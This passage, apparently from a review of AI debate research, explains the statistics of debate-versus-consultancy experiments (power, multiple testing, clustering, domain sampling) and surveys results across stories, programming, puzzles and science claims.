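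Elasky and colleagues report about 30 comparisons and correct for multiple testing within groups of related comparisons, but not across all of them. Their main group contains the five pairs of models, and they use Holm's method, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. The three pairs that benefited from debate pass, with p-values of 0.003 or less, and the fourth fails, with a p-value of 0.23. Applying Bonferroni's method to all 30 or so comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.0017. The result with a p-value of 0.003 would then fail, but the other two would still pass because their p-values are reported as below 0.001.

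### The same estimate from 976 problems and 120 puzzles

Two of those three results have the same estimated benefit, a 0.140 gain in macro-F1, but very different precision. For the Qwen models on 976 programming problems, the 95% interval is 0.105 to 0.178. For 120 logic puzzles, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the debater and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it is 0.061 to 0.227.

Both intervals exclude zero, so both are evidence that debate helped. But the puzzle result is compatible with a benefit less than half the estimate or more than one and a half times it, so the matching estimates don't show that debate helps equally with programming and logic.

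The puzzle interval is 2.3 times as wide as the programming interval. The number of questions alone would make it √(976/120), or 2.9, times as wide, so the results must also have varied less among the puzzles than among the programming problems. The researchers would have needed about 620 puzzles to match the precision of the programming result, but the evaluation set they used, from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, has 120.

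With Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge, the benefit on the same puzzles was 0.157 (interval 0.062 to 0.258). This helps to show that the effect is not limited to the Gemini models. It is weaker evidence about other puzzles, because if these 120 happened to suit debate, they may have inflated both results.

The standard error formula for a proportion does not apply to macro-F1, which is not an average of scores on individual questions. Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap instead:

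1. Draw 976 problems at random from the 976, allowing repeats, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate macro-F1 for debate and for consultancy on those problems, and subtract.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that bootstrap intervals for an F1 score were too narrow on small samples. They tested single scores on up to 100 questions, not differences between protocols, but the puzzle interval may be somewhat too narrow for the same reason. This is less of a concern with 976 problems.

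### What a null result leaves open

For the other two pairs of models, debate had no detectable benefit. The estimated benefit was 0.014 with gpt-oss models (interval −0.009 to 0.037) and −0.002 with the smaller Qwen pair (−0.034 to 0.031). To interpret such results, a reader needs to know how small a benefit the experiment could have detected.

Power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and the effect that gives them that power is the minimum detectable effect:

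minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true effect were that large, only half of all estimates would be significant. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% would be, and this is the minimum detectable effect. Elasky and colleagues had standard errors of about 0.012 for the gpt-oss models and 0.017 for the smaller Qwen models, so their minimum detectable effects were about 0.033 and 0.046.

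A true benefit of 0.02 for the gpt-oss models would therefore have produced a significant result only about 38% of the time. A benefit of that size might matter in practice, and it lies well inside the measured interval. The researchers therefore read these results as evidence against a benefit larger than about 3 to 5 points, "not as strict nulls".

In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of how models edit code, changing the wording of the feedback appeared to improve one model's results by 27.6 points. The minimum detectable effect for that comparison was 34.9 points, so the study could neither establish nor rule out an effect of that size. It ran each of 36 tasks 13 times, but the repeated runs were often so similar that the number of tasks limited its statistical power.

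To show that a protocol makes no important difference, researchers first decide on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 0.05, the gpt-oss interval lies within it and debate made no important difference, but if the limit is 0.02, the question is still open. The minimum detectable effect is mainly useful before an experiment, and the interval is a better guide afterwards.

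Researchers can estimate power in advance from the number of questions and how often they expect the protocols to disagree. For small effects, the standard error in points is roughly 100 × √(disagreement rate / n). If debate and consultancy give different results on 20% of questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 18 points with 47 questions, 11 with 128, 6 with 400 and 4 with 976. Detecting a 3-point effect would take about 1,750 questions. Miller, using different assumptions and no run-to-run noise, gets 969 for the same effect.

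On these assumptions, a test on 128 questions from a single task, as in the 2024 setup checks by Kenton and colleagues, would detect a true 2-point effect only about 8% of the time, barely more often than it would produce a false alarm. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance for outside testers of AI systems from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, when choosing a set of questions.

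### Why small experiments exaggerate

A small experiment that finds an effect will probably overstate its size. Suppose debate's true advantage over consultancy is 3 points, and many teams each test it on 128 questions, with the two protocols disagreeing on 20% of them. The standard error is about 4 points, so an estimate has to reach about 7.7 points to be significant. Any team that gets a significant result in debate's favour will therefore overestimate the benefit by a factor of at least 2.6.

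About 12% of the teams will get a significant result. About 3% of those results will favour consultancy. The rest will favour debate and show an average benefit of 9.7 points, more than three times the true benefit. If only the teams whose significant results favour debate publish, readers will see several independent experiments that together suggest a benefit of almost 10 points.

A statistically significant result can exaggerate the true difference, which statisticians call a Type M (magnitude) error, or reverse its direction, which they call a Type S (sign) error. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimated both for comparisons between language-processing systems. Both get worse when there are fewer questions, the true difference is smaller, or the systems disagree more often. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes an extreme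 case that the statisticians Gelman and Carlin simulated, with 6% power. Significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

The error can carry over into the next experiment. A team that believes the 9.7-point estimate might calculate that about 170 new questions are enough to confirm it. If the true effect is 3 points, that follow-up would have only about a 14% chance of success. It would probably fail, and the failure would look like evidence that debate had stopped working, perhaps because of a new model or prompt, when the original estimate was simply too high.

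The exaggeration depends on power, not on the p-value alone, so it is smallest in the largest experiments. The 0.140 benefit on 976 programming problems is about 7.5 standard errors from zero, and with that much power, little luck was needed to reach significance. The puzzle result is a little over 3 standard errors from zero, so some inflation is more plausible. The fall from 7 out of 8 to 2 out of 8 is the most suspect, because with only eight questions, only a very large change would have attracted attention.

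More questions cannot correct for everything the standard error leaves out, including variation between domains. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied evaluations that use a model as judge. Ordinary standard errors for these evaluations ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt, and in two applications they were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included both. With more data, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because they narrowed without allowing for those choices.

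## Why more questions cannot replace more domains

Suppose a team tests debate on story questions, programming problems and logic puzzles, and judges do better with debate than with consultancy. More questions from the same three sources would strengthen the evidence that debate helps on these three tasks. They would add much less evidence that debate helps on tasks of this kind in general, including ones the team never tried, such as checking a contract or reading a medical history.

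### Fixed and random factors

A factor is anything that varies within an experiment, such as the judge, the question or the domain. Researchers treat a factor as fixed when they want to draw conclusions only about the cases they tested, and as random when those cases stand in for a larger set. The protocol is normally fixed, because debate and consultancy are not sampled from a larger set of protocols. The domain is fixed if researchers claim only that debate helped with stories, programs and puzzles, and random if they extend the claim to similar tasks.

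The psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out this difference in a 1973 critique of research on language and memory. Researchers treated the people in their experiments as a sample but analysed the words as though they were the whole language. Suppose psychologists ask people to memorise 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the nouns happen to be unusually vivid. People will remember more of the nouns. Testing a thousand more people on the same 40 words will measure that gap more precisely, but it won't show that nouns in general are easier to remember.

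Clark called the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", and the critique had "a profound effect" on later analyses, according to Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. Clark's remedy combined two tests. Each produces an F value, which compares the size of a difference with the noise around it. F1 measures the noise from person to person and F2 from word to word. The combined value is

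min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

An F of about 4 is usually enough for significance in an experiment of moderate size. If F1 is 9 and F2 is 5, the difference is significant on both tests, but min F′ is 45/14, or about 3.2, so the difference is not significant on the combined test.

Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how much the choice of test matters. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. With the usual 5% threshold, that would mean a false positive in at least half of all experiments where no real difference exists. But the combined test often misses real differences when the words vary little.

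The same problem arises outside language research. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) give the example of experiments in which researchers show people photographs of particular Black and white faces and draw conclusions about attitudes to the two groups. The photographs are a sample, but researchers seldom allow for that in their analysis. Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed model, which estimates the variation among participants and among photographs together. Without such a step, Wolsiefer and colleagues write in a paper on similar tests, the results extend to new participants "but only if the exact same stimuli are used".

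In a debate experiment, the judges correspond to the participants and the questions to the photographs. Each question also belongs to a domain, which adds another level. Using the same questions for both protocols cancels out the difficulty that affects both equally. But if debate helps more with stories than with puzzles, that difference remains, and the average benefit depends on which domains the researchers chose.

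Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, applies the argument to psychology as a whole. Yarkoni argues that a verbal hypothesis and the statistical model that tests it should refer to "roughly the same set of hypothetical observations". The claim "debate helps weaker judges" covers many judges, models, prompts and domains. A confidence interval that accounts only for the choice of questions applies to a much narrower claim, about the particular judges, models, prompts and domains in the experiment.

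### The limit set by the number of domains

Suppose researchers average the protocol effect over D domains, with n questions in each. If the domains are a random sample of those the claim covers, then

variance of the average effect = σ_d² / D + σ_q² / (D × n)

where σ_d is the standard deviation of debate's true benefit from domain to domain, and σ_q is the standard deviation from question to question within a domain. The square root of this variance is the standard error. Adding questions to the same domains shrinks only σ_q² / (D × n), whereas adding domains shrinks both parts.

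Suppose a team asks enough questions to know exactly how much debate helps in three domains: 16 points for stories, 10 for programming and 4 for logic. The average benefit is 10 points, and the standard deviation between domains is 6. As an estimate of the benefit for tasks of this kind in general, that average has a standard error of 6/√3, or about 3.5 points, and more questions about the same three domains can't reduce it.

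The team has to estimate how much domains vary from only three of them, which could easily be more alike than usual. Student's t distribution allows for this by using a larger multiplier for the standard error, 4.30 for three domains. This gives a margin of about 15 points and a 95% interval from −5 to 25. A multiplier of 1.96 would give a margin of 6.8 points, but it assumes the team knows how much domains vary in general. Although debate helped in all three domains, the average benefit across tasks of this kind could still be zero.

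In the next table, the standard deviation is still 6 points between domains and is now 45 points between questions. We would expect roughly 45 points if debate and consultancy gave different results on 20% of questions.

| Domains | Questions in each | Total questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 384 | 4.1 points | 17.8 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.6 points | 15.3 points |
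| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.5 points | 14.9 points |
| 9 | 43 | 387 | 3.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 30 | 13 | 390 | 2.5 points | 5.1 points |

Fewer than 400 questions spread over nine domains give a margin less than half as wide as 30,000 questions from three.

Three domains would be enough if debate's benefit hardly varied between domains, but three are too few to show how much it varies. If three measured effects have a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 3 to 38 points, assuming the effects are normally distributed.

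The average is also not what everyone needs. Someone who wants to use debate for checking contracts needs to know its benefit in that one new domain, which could lie well above or below the average. For a single new domain, the margin is

4.30 × 6 × √(1 + 1/3) = 30 points

so the prediction runs from −20 to 40. With 30 domains, the margin for a new one would still be about 12 points, because a precise average doesn't make the domains any more alike.

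### 75,000 verdicts on 100 statements

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models. All of them concern the same 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. The verdicts therefore fall into clusters, or groups of results that tend to resemble each other. A judge who thinks that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft will probably misjudge several of the ten supersonic pairs, because the researchers wrote the false statement in each pair to fit that belief.

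A standard formula converts clustered results into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of results and m is the number in each cluster. The correlation ρ is 0 if results from the same cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they are identical. If ρ is 0.1 within topics, 75,000 verdicts on ten topics, or 7,500 per topic, carry about as much information as 100 independent verdicts. Doubling the total to 150,000 on the same topics would still give the equivalent of about 100. The experiment's verdicts come from more than 40 set-ups with different judges and protocols, so no single comparison uses them all, but each set-up draws on the same ten topics.

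Carro and colleagues' tests allow for some kinds of clustering and not others:

| Comparison | What the test treats as independent | Allows for shared topics? |
|---|---|---|
| One person, before and after debate or consultancy | Each person | No |
| One person, asked after the debate about a different statement on the same topic | Each topic, for the confidence interval | Yes, for the interval |
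| People who discuss the debate in a group | Each chat room | No |
| One model judge, before and after debate | Each verdict | No |
| Panels of model judges | Each statement | No |

The tests for single model judges also count two verdicts per statement, because the judge sees every debate twice, once with the arguments in each order. If the judge usually rules the same way both times, about 200 verdicts contain little more information than 100.

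Shared topics could make the main result for people statistically insignificant. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people, with a p-value of 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4 switched the other way. The p-value for that split is about 0.003 before correction. If ρ for these changes were 0.1, the 92 people would count as about 51 independent people, the uncorrected p-value would rise to about 0.02, and the same correction would take it well above 0.05.

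The data suggest that accuracy varied little from topic to topic, which is somewhat reassuring. When the researchers asked people about a different statement on the same topic, accuracy after debate was 58.4%, with an interval of 49% to 67% after allowing for topics. An ordinary interval for 89 people would run from about 48% to 69%, so allowing for topics didn't widen it. This evidence is limited, because intervals that allow for topics tend to be too narrow when there are only ten topics.

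Even if the analysis accounted perfectly for differences between topics, its results would apply only to topics like these ten. In all ten, the true stance is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress, and the false stance is that they haven't or can't. Debate might have helped people tell good arguments from bad, or it might have made them readier to believe in technical achievements. Either effect would raise accuracy on all ten topics, so adding 10,000 statements of the same form wouldn't show which one occurred. Adding a topic on which the impressive claim is false, such as the 1989 announcement of cold fusion, could help distinguish the two effects.

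Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment covered more varied material, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and took about 5 million model calls. For their main comparison, they calculated confidence intervals by pooling the questions from all tasks of the same type. The three tasks with a hidden article had 384 questions in total. If all 384 count as independent, the margin of error at 75% accuracy is 4.3 percentage points.

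Treating the questions as independent is more reasonable here than in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where ten statements about supersonic aircraft all depend on the same fact. Questions drawn at random from a large dataset have little bearing on each other. The 4.3-point margin of error is therefore fair for average accuracy on those three datasets. But a claim about hidden-article tasks in general rests on three domains, so its margin of error would have to reflect how much those domains differ.

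### Why benchmarks are not a random sample

The variance formula assumes that researchers draw domains at random, but nobody does. Debate researchers mostly use existing benchmarks (standard collections of questions with known answers), which they choose for practical reasons. Kenton and colleagues chose one set of story questions because it allowed comparison with earlier work, a reading test because its short articles made experiments faster, and an exam collection because it was familiar and covered many subjects. They included a test of common misconceptions because truthfulness is "a key hope of debate". These reasons are sensible, but they don't make the nine tasks typical of the work that people might one day use debate to supervise.

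Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and say they chose the topics at random. A random choice supports conclusions only about the pool it comes from, and their pool was limited to topics that have an objectively verifiable answer but that a layperson could still have an opinion about. They point out that politically polarised subjects, on which people have stronger opinions, often have no objectively verifiable answer.

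Researchers need a known answer to score the judge, but debate is meant for questions whose answers the supervisor can't check. Every benchmark therefore differs from the intended use in the same way. Going from 9 benchmarks to 90 would make the average more precise but wouldn't correct this bias, because all 90 would have known answers.

Testing debate only on questions with checkable answers could bias the results in either direction. On such questions, the honest debater can often point to decisive evidence, such as a line in the story or an input that makes a program fail. A dispute over whether an economic policy will work may offer no such evidence, so benchmarks could exaggerate the benefit of debate. But a model judge may be able to answer checkable questions from its training data without the debate, which shrinks the measured benefit. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, model judges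 that were not prompted to adopt a particular belief answered correctly about 80% of the time before the debate began.

The way researchers produce wrong answers is also part of the sample. Kenton and colleagues generally paired the right answer with a random wrong one from the original multiple-choice question, which may be easy to refute. Khan and colleagues used the wrong answer that had tempted the most human readers. In one of Kenton and colleagues' logic tasks, the wrong answers are altered versions of correct ones, so each contains a definite, planted error for the opponent to find, which real disputes don't always have.

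Using questions with no agreed answer wouldn't solve the problem. Carro and colleagues concluded that such questions could show whether debate changes people's minds, but not whether it improves their judgement. Researchers therefore have to do some extrapolating from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, and to justify it they need both a sample of benchmarks and an argument about why debate works.

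### What a few domains can establish

Yarkoni's critics object to the idea that general claims need a sample of everything they cover. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, argue that the full set of ways to test a psychological concept "is impossible to define", so researchers can't sample from it. Domains have the same problem, because nobody can list every kind of question that debate might one day settle, or say whether algebra and geometry count as one domain or two.

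The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify the narrow interval. Without a defined population of domains, the 15-point margin in the invented case has no exact meaning. It still illustrates how uncertain the general claim would be if the three domains were a fair sample, and researchers who chose them for convenience can't justify claiming more certainty than that. Lakens and colleagues would judge general claims in other ways, such as falsification, in which researchers state a bold general claim and look for cases that contradict it.

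A single domain can be enough to test some claims about debate. If someone claims that debate always helps weaker judges, one task on which it reliably fails to help refutes the claim. One task on which debate reliably helps shows that the method can work, which was an open question when Irving and colleagues proposed it. For both purposes, the domain is a fixed factor, and researchers need more questions. With a thousand questions about stories, they can establish whether debate helps judges with those stories. If it does, the result shows that debate can work, even if it fails on programs or puzzles.

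Agreement between domains is informative as well. Suppose that debate had no general tendency to help or harm, so that each domain was equally likely to favour either protocol. The chance that all D domains would point the same way is

p = 2 × (1/2)^D

If all three of three domains agree, p is 0.25, which is weak evidence. If all nine of nine agree, p is about 0.004. At least six domains are needed to reach the 0.05 threshold, and p is 0.03 when all six agree. With nine domains, one exception keeps p below the threshold at 0.04, but two raise it to 0.18.

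Debate beat consultancy with assigned sides on all nine of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, which is better evidence of a general advantage than any number of questions from one task. It is evidence about the direction of the effect, not its size. The p-value of 0.004 for nine out of nine is also somewhat too low, because two of the tasks use the same set of difficult science questions, once with an explanatory article and once without. Counting them as one task gives eight out of eight and a p-value of 0.008. Even then the tasks are not fully separate, because they all share a debater model and most of their prompt wording.

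Donkin and colleagues (2021) give a different reply to Yarkoni in *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories*. They argue that general knowledge comes from a theory of what settings have in common, not from repeating an observation in many of them. On this view, an explanation of when debate helps would be more useful than a list of 30 domains where it helped. The explanation could be tried on domains not on the list, such as contracts or medical histories.

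*Small is beautiful*, a defence of experiments with few participants, makes the related complaint that psychologists use statistics as "a kind of crutch" and neglect measurement and theory. Many theories predict only that one condition will do better than another. "Debate beats consultancy" is such a prediction, and it has a 50% chance of being right in any one domain even if the protocols are equally good. A theory that predicted how five domains rank by how much debate helps would have only a 1 in 120 chance of being right by luck.

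Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not so far ahead that the judge can't evaluate their arguments. If so, the benefit should be small when the gap in capability is narrow, larger when it is moderate and small again when it is very wide. Three domains chosen to have those gaps would test the idea more severely than three convenient benchmarks, if the researchers measured the gaps and wrote down the predicted pattern before running any debates.

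## How the benefit of debate has varied from task to task

The first experiments in which people judged written debates found no benefit from debate. Later teams found large benefits on questions from the same collection, then got mixed results when they tried debate on other tasks.

### Null results and gains on the same stories

Early work relied on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a text to write convincing cases for a right answer and a wrong one. Other people, who had not read the whole text, saw both cases and chose an answer. The cases did not make them more accurate.

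Neither side could reply to the other in that format, so there were no rebuttals, which are supposed to expose the weaker case. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

Michael and colleagues used QuALITY again and let the judge decide when each debate ended. When people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 did the arguing, the figures were 78% and 80%, with no detectable difference. On a five-point scale, judges rated GPT-4 1.6 and the human debaters 2.5 for engaging with an opponent's arguments. GPT-4 was also much worse than people at making a wrong answer convincing, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

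Khan and colleagues then found a benefit with AI debaters. On 47 questions, human judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy. Model judges scored 76% and 54%. A model judge with no help scored 48%, and one that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three-fifths of that gap.

People with no help scored 60%, but on a separate batch of 24 questions, so part of the 28-point gain from debate may come from a difference in difficulty between the two batches. If each question is treated as a single independent observation, the margin of error on the gain is about 22 points. This overstates the uncertainty, because several people answered each question. A real benefit is therefore likely, but its size is unclear.

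It is also unclear why debate worked for Khan and colleagues' AI debaters and not for Michael and colleagues' GPT-4. In their final test, Khan and colleagues used a newer model and picked the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments. But debate also beat consultancy in their first trial with people, on 32 questions, when they used a version of GPT-4 and took whatever argument it produced. The two teams also used different prompts, judges and questions. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, partly because Michael and colleagues' judges had sometimes stopped too early. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so any of them could be responsible.

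A 2023 progress update by Ansh Radhakrishnan on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives minor support. In his experiment, models debated QuALITY questions for one round in front of a model judge, and Kenton and colleagues describe the results as promising. Radhakrishnan also worked on the paper by Khan and colleagues, so the two results are not fully independent.

### Nine tasks and a harder baseline

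Kenton and colleagues (2024) took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges. Three tasks had a text that only the debaters could read: QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, and experts' explanations of difficult science questions. Five had no hidden text and covered exam subjects, common misconceptions, mathematics, formal logic, and the same science questions without the explanations. The ninth combined images with college-level questions.

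Debate beat consultancy with assigned sides on every task, but against direct question answering the result depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, with a hidden article | Debate against direct answering, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No detectable difference (p = 0.10) |
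| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself, so we can learn little from its results about weak judges supervising stronger models. Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most relevant judges, and only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited when nothing was hidden from the judge. Even that benefit, with a p-value of 0.037, is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for four judges, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate did not differ detectably from direct answering.

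Every judge did best when it could read the article itself. Debate therefore only partly made up for the missing text, and a supervisor who could read the source would do better to read it.

Kenton and colleagues also tested having the AI argue for the answer it would choose itself. When its choice was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice the error if another debater opposed it than if it was the only adviser, a setup called open consultancy. When its choice was right, judges did slightly worse with an opponent present. Because the AI usually chose correctly, open consultancy produced higher overall accuracy on the article tasks. Someone who mainly wants to catch the AI's mistakes could still prefer debate.

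### Disputed claims, programs and puzzles

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject about which judges already had opinions. They used 121 factual claims about COVID-19 and recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant and had reference sources to cite. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions.

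Accuracy rose from 63.2% before debate to 70.1% after it, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's final advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the second figure could be chance (p = 0.2). The difference between the groups could also be chance (p = 0.13 in a model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person).

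The 10-point lead over consultancy depends heavily on the assigned sides. From the published breakdown by consultant, people were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. Suppose a consultant chose its own side and was right a share x of the time, and people responded to it in the same way. It would match debate when

0.84x + 0.37(1 − x) = 0.70

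which gives x = 0.70. A consultant that was right more often than that would beat debate. The true threshold may be higher, because in Kenton and colleagues' data judges did worse with consultants that had chosen a wrong answer themselves than with those assigned one, probably because the questions were harder.

Elasky and colleagues removed this weakness from the baseline by letting both proposers and critics take the side they believed. The gains in three of their five pairings, one on programming problems and two on logic puzzles, came mainly from judging wrong solutions more accurately. F1 rose by between 0.21 and 0.25 for "incorrect" verdicts and by between 0.04 and 0.07 for "correct" verdicts.

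In those three pairings, the judge did about as well with only the solution and the critic's opening verdict as with the whole debate, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The benefit therefore came from the critic's independent check. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that one round worked about as well as three, although Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

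In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise makes debate look more effective than the final scores do. For 92 people, 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing (p is about 0.18), and debate's 9-point lead over consultancy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower, perhaps by bad luck, which left it more room to recover.

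The pattern of changed answers is more convincing. Of the people who began with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one, while only 11% of those who began with the right answer abandoned it. If people had guessed again, the two rates should have been similar.

Model judges that had not been prompted to hold a particular belief showed no common pattern:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
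|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

These verdicts share ten topics, so the p-values are probably too low, but Gemma's 25-point loss is too large to dismiss easily. It had been right about most of the statements, but after reading a debate it did no better than chance.

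### Does debate help only when the judge lacks information?

The most common explanation for the mixed results is that debate helps when information is hidden from the judge, who must then rely on the debaters for facts. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this explanation, as do less prominent tests by Khan and colleagues. Before settling on stories, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten benchmarks with nothing hidden. Debate did worse than the best single-model method on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Pairing GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't help either.

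In another test, Kenton and colleagues found that model judges did much better when debaters could supply only quotations than when they could also argue, because the arguments helped the wrong side more. They took this as a sign that most of the benefit on stories comes from checked quotations rather than argument. Competition may still matter, since two opponents choose the quotations and each has a reason to find what the other leaves out.

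The successes reported by Elasky and colleagues are harder to explain by saying that debaters have information the judge lacks, because their judges could see the whole problem and the whole solution. A critic might point out an input that makes a program fail, but the judge could in principle have found that input alone. If "information" includes anything the judge has overlooked, the explanation covers every success and no longer predicts where debate will fail.

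Elasky and colleagues propose, more narrowly, that debate helps if the critic is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely repeating them. In the three pairings that benefited, judges checked for themselves in at least 88% of the correct verdicts sampled from consultancies and debates. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges checked less often once a critic spoke. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate.

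The gap between the debater's and the judge's ability to solve the problems distinguishes the pairings less clearly. On programming, the debater's solve rate exceeded the judge's by 8.5 points in the pairing that benefited from debate, and by 8.7 and 13.2 points in the two that did not.

With only five pairings, however, a measure with no connection to debate would still rank the three successes above the two failures one time in ten. The researchers considered at least three measures (the judge's raw ability, how much better each model was at checking than at solving, and the gap between critic and judge), and the chance that at least one of three unrelated measures would fit perfectly is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The link between the critic-judge gap and the gain from debate is also partly automatic, because if the judge adopts the verdicts of a better critic, the gain has to be roughly the difference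 between them.

Two further checks make the account more plausible. Giving the strongest programming pair a second consultant instead of a critic raised macro-F1 by only 0.021, which could be due to chance, so extra text and computation do not explain the gain from adding a critic. The benefit of debate also shrank when the researchers used a more capable judge, as their account predicts.

### Room to improve and the type of judge

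A judge that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from debate. Carro and colleagues say this is why their model judges, most of which started above 84% accuracy, gained less than those of Khan and colleagues, which started near 50%. Arnesen and colleagues, who trained their debaters, saw a similar pattern, with debate leading double consultancy by 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones.

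Low initial accuracy leaves room for improvement, but debate can help only if the debaters supply something useful and the judge can recognise it. Gemma 3 4B started with lower accuracy than GPT-5.2, and its accuracy fell further. When the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a true or a false belief, its accuracy began at 52% and ended at 51%. Khan and colleagues also tried graduate-level science questions, on which GPT-4 was right less than 40% of the time. Debate didn't seem to help there because the debaters didn't know enough to build a good case.

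The title of Carro and colleagues' paper contrasts people, who corrected their judgements, with weaker models, which did not. But the people started with much lower accuracy than most of the models, so a fairer comparison would match the two groups on initial accuracy.

Other experiments do not show a consistent human advantage. After debates about stories, people beat the best model judge by 12 points. On the COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues found almost no difference, with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when the researchers gave both it and the debaters the demographic details and beliefs of their human participants. Elasky and colleagues used only model judges and found clear gains from debate, while debate did not help the people in the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues.

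### Why the task is not the only difference

Each of these explanations draws on comparisons between experiments that differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Material | What only the debaters had | Debaters | Judges | Consultant's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Stories | The story | People, GPT-4 | People | Assigned |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories | The story | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo | People, models | Assigned |
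| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Nine tasks | An article, on three tasks | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Models | Assigned, and chosen |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | Reference sources | GPT-4o | People, models | Assigned |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programs, puzzles | Nothing | Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemini, Claude | Models | Chosen |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Science and technology | Nothing | Claude Opus 4.5 | People, models | Assigned |

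The prompts differ too, and the one direct test of judge instructions shows that wording alone can halve a measured benefit. Khan and colleagues found a 22-point advantage for debate over consultancy with a GPT-4-Turbo judge, while Carro and colleagues detected none when they used Claude Sonnet 4. The second experiment was about technology instead of fiction, but it also had a different debater, a different judge, no hidden text, no checked quotations, a ban on conceding and a requirement to defend a wider false belief. Comparing the two results therefore can't show how much the change of subject contributed.

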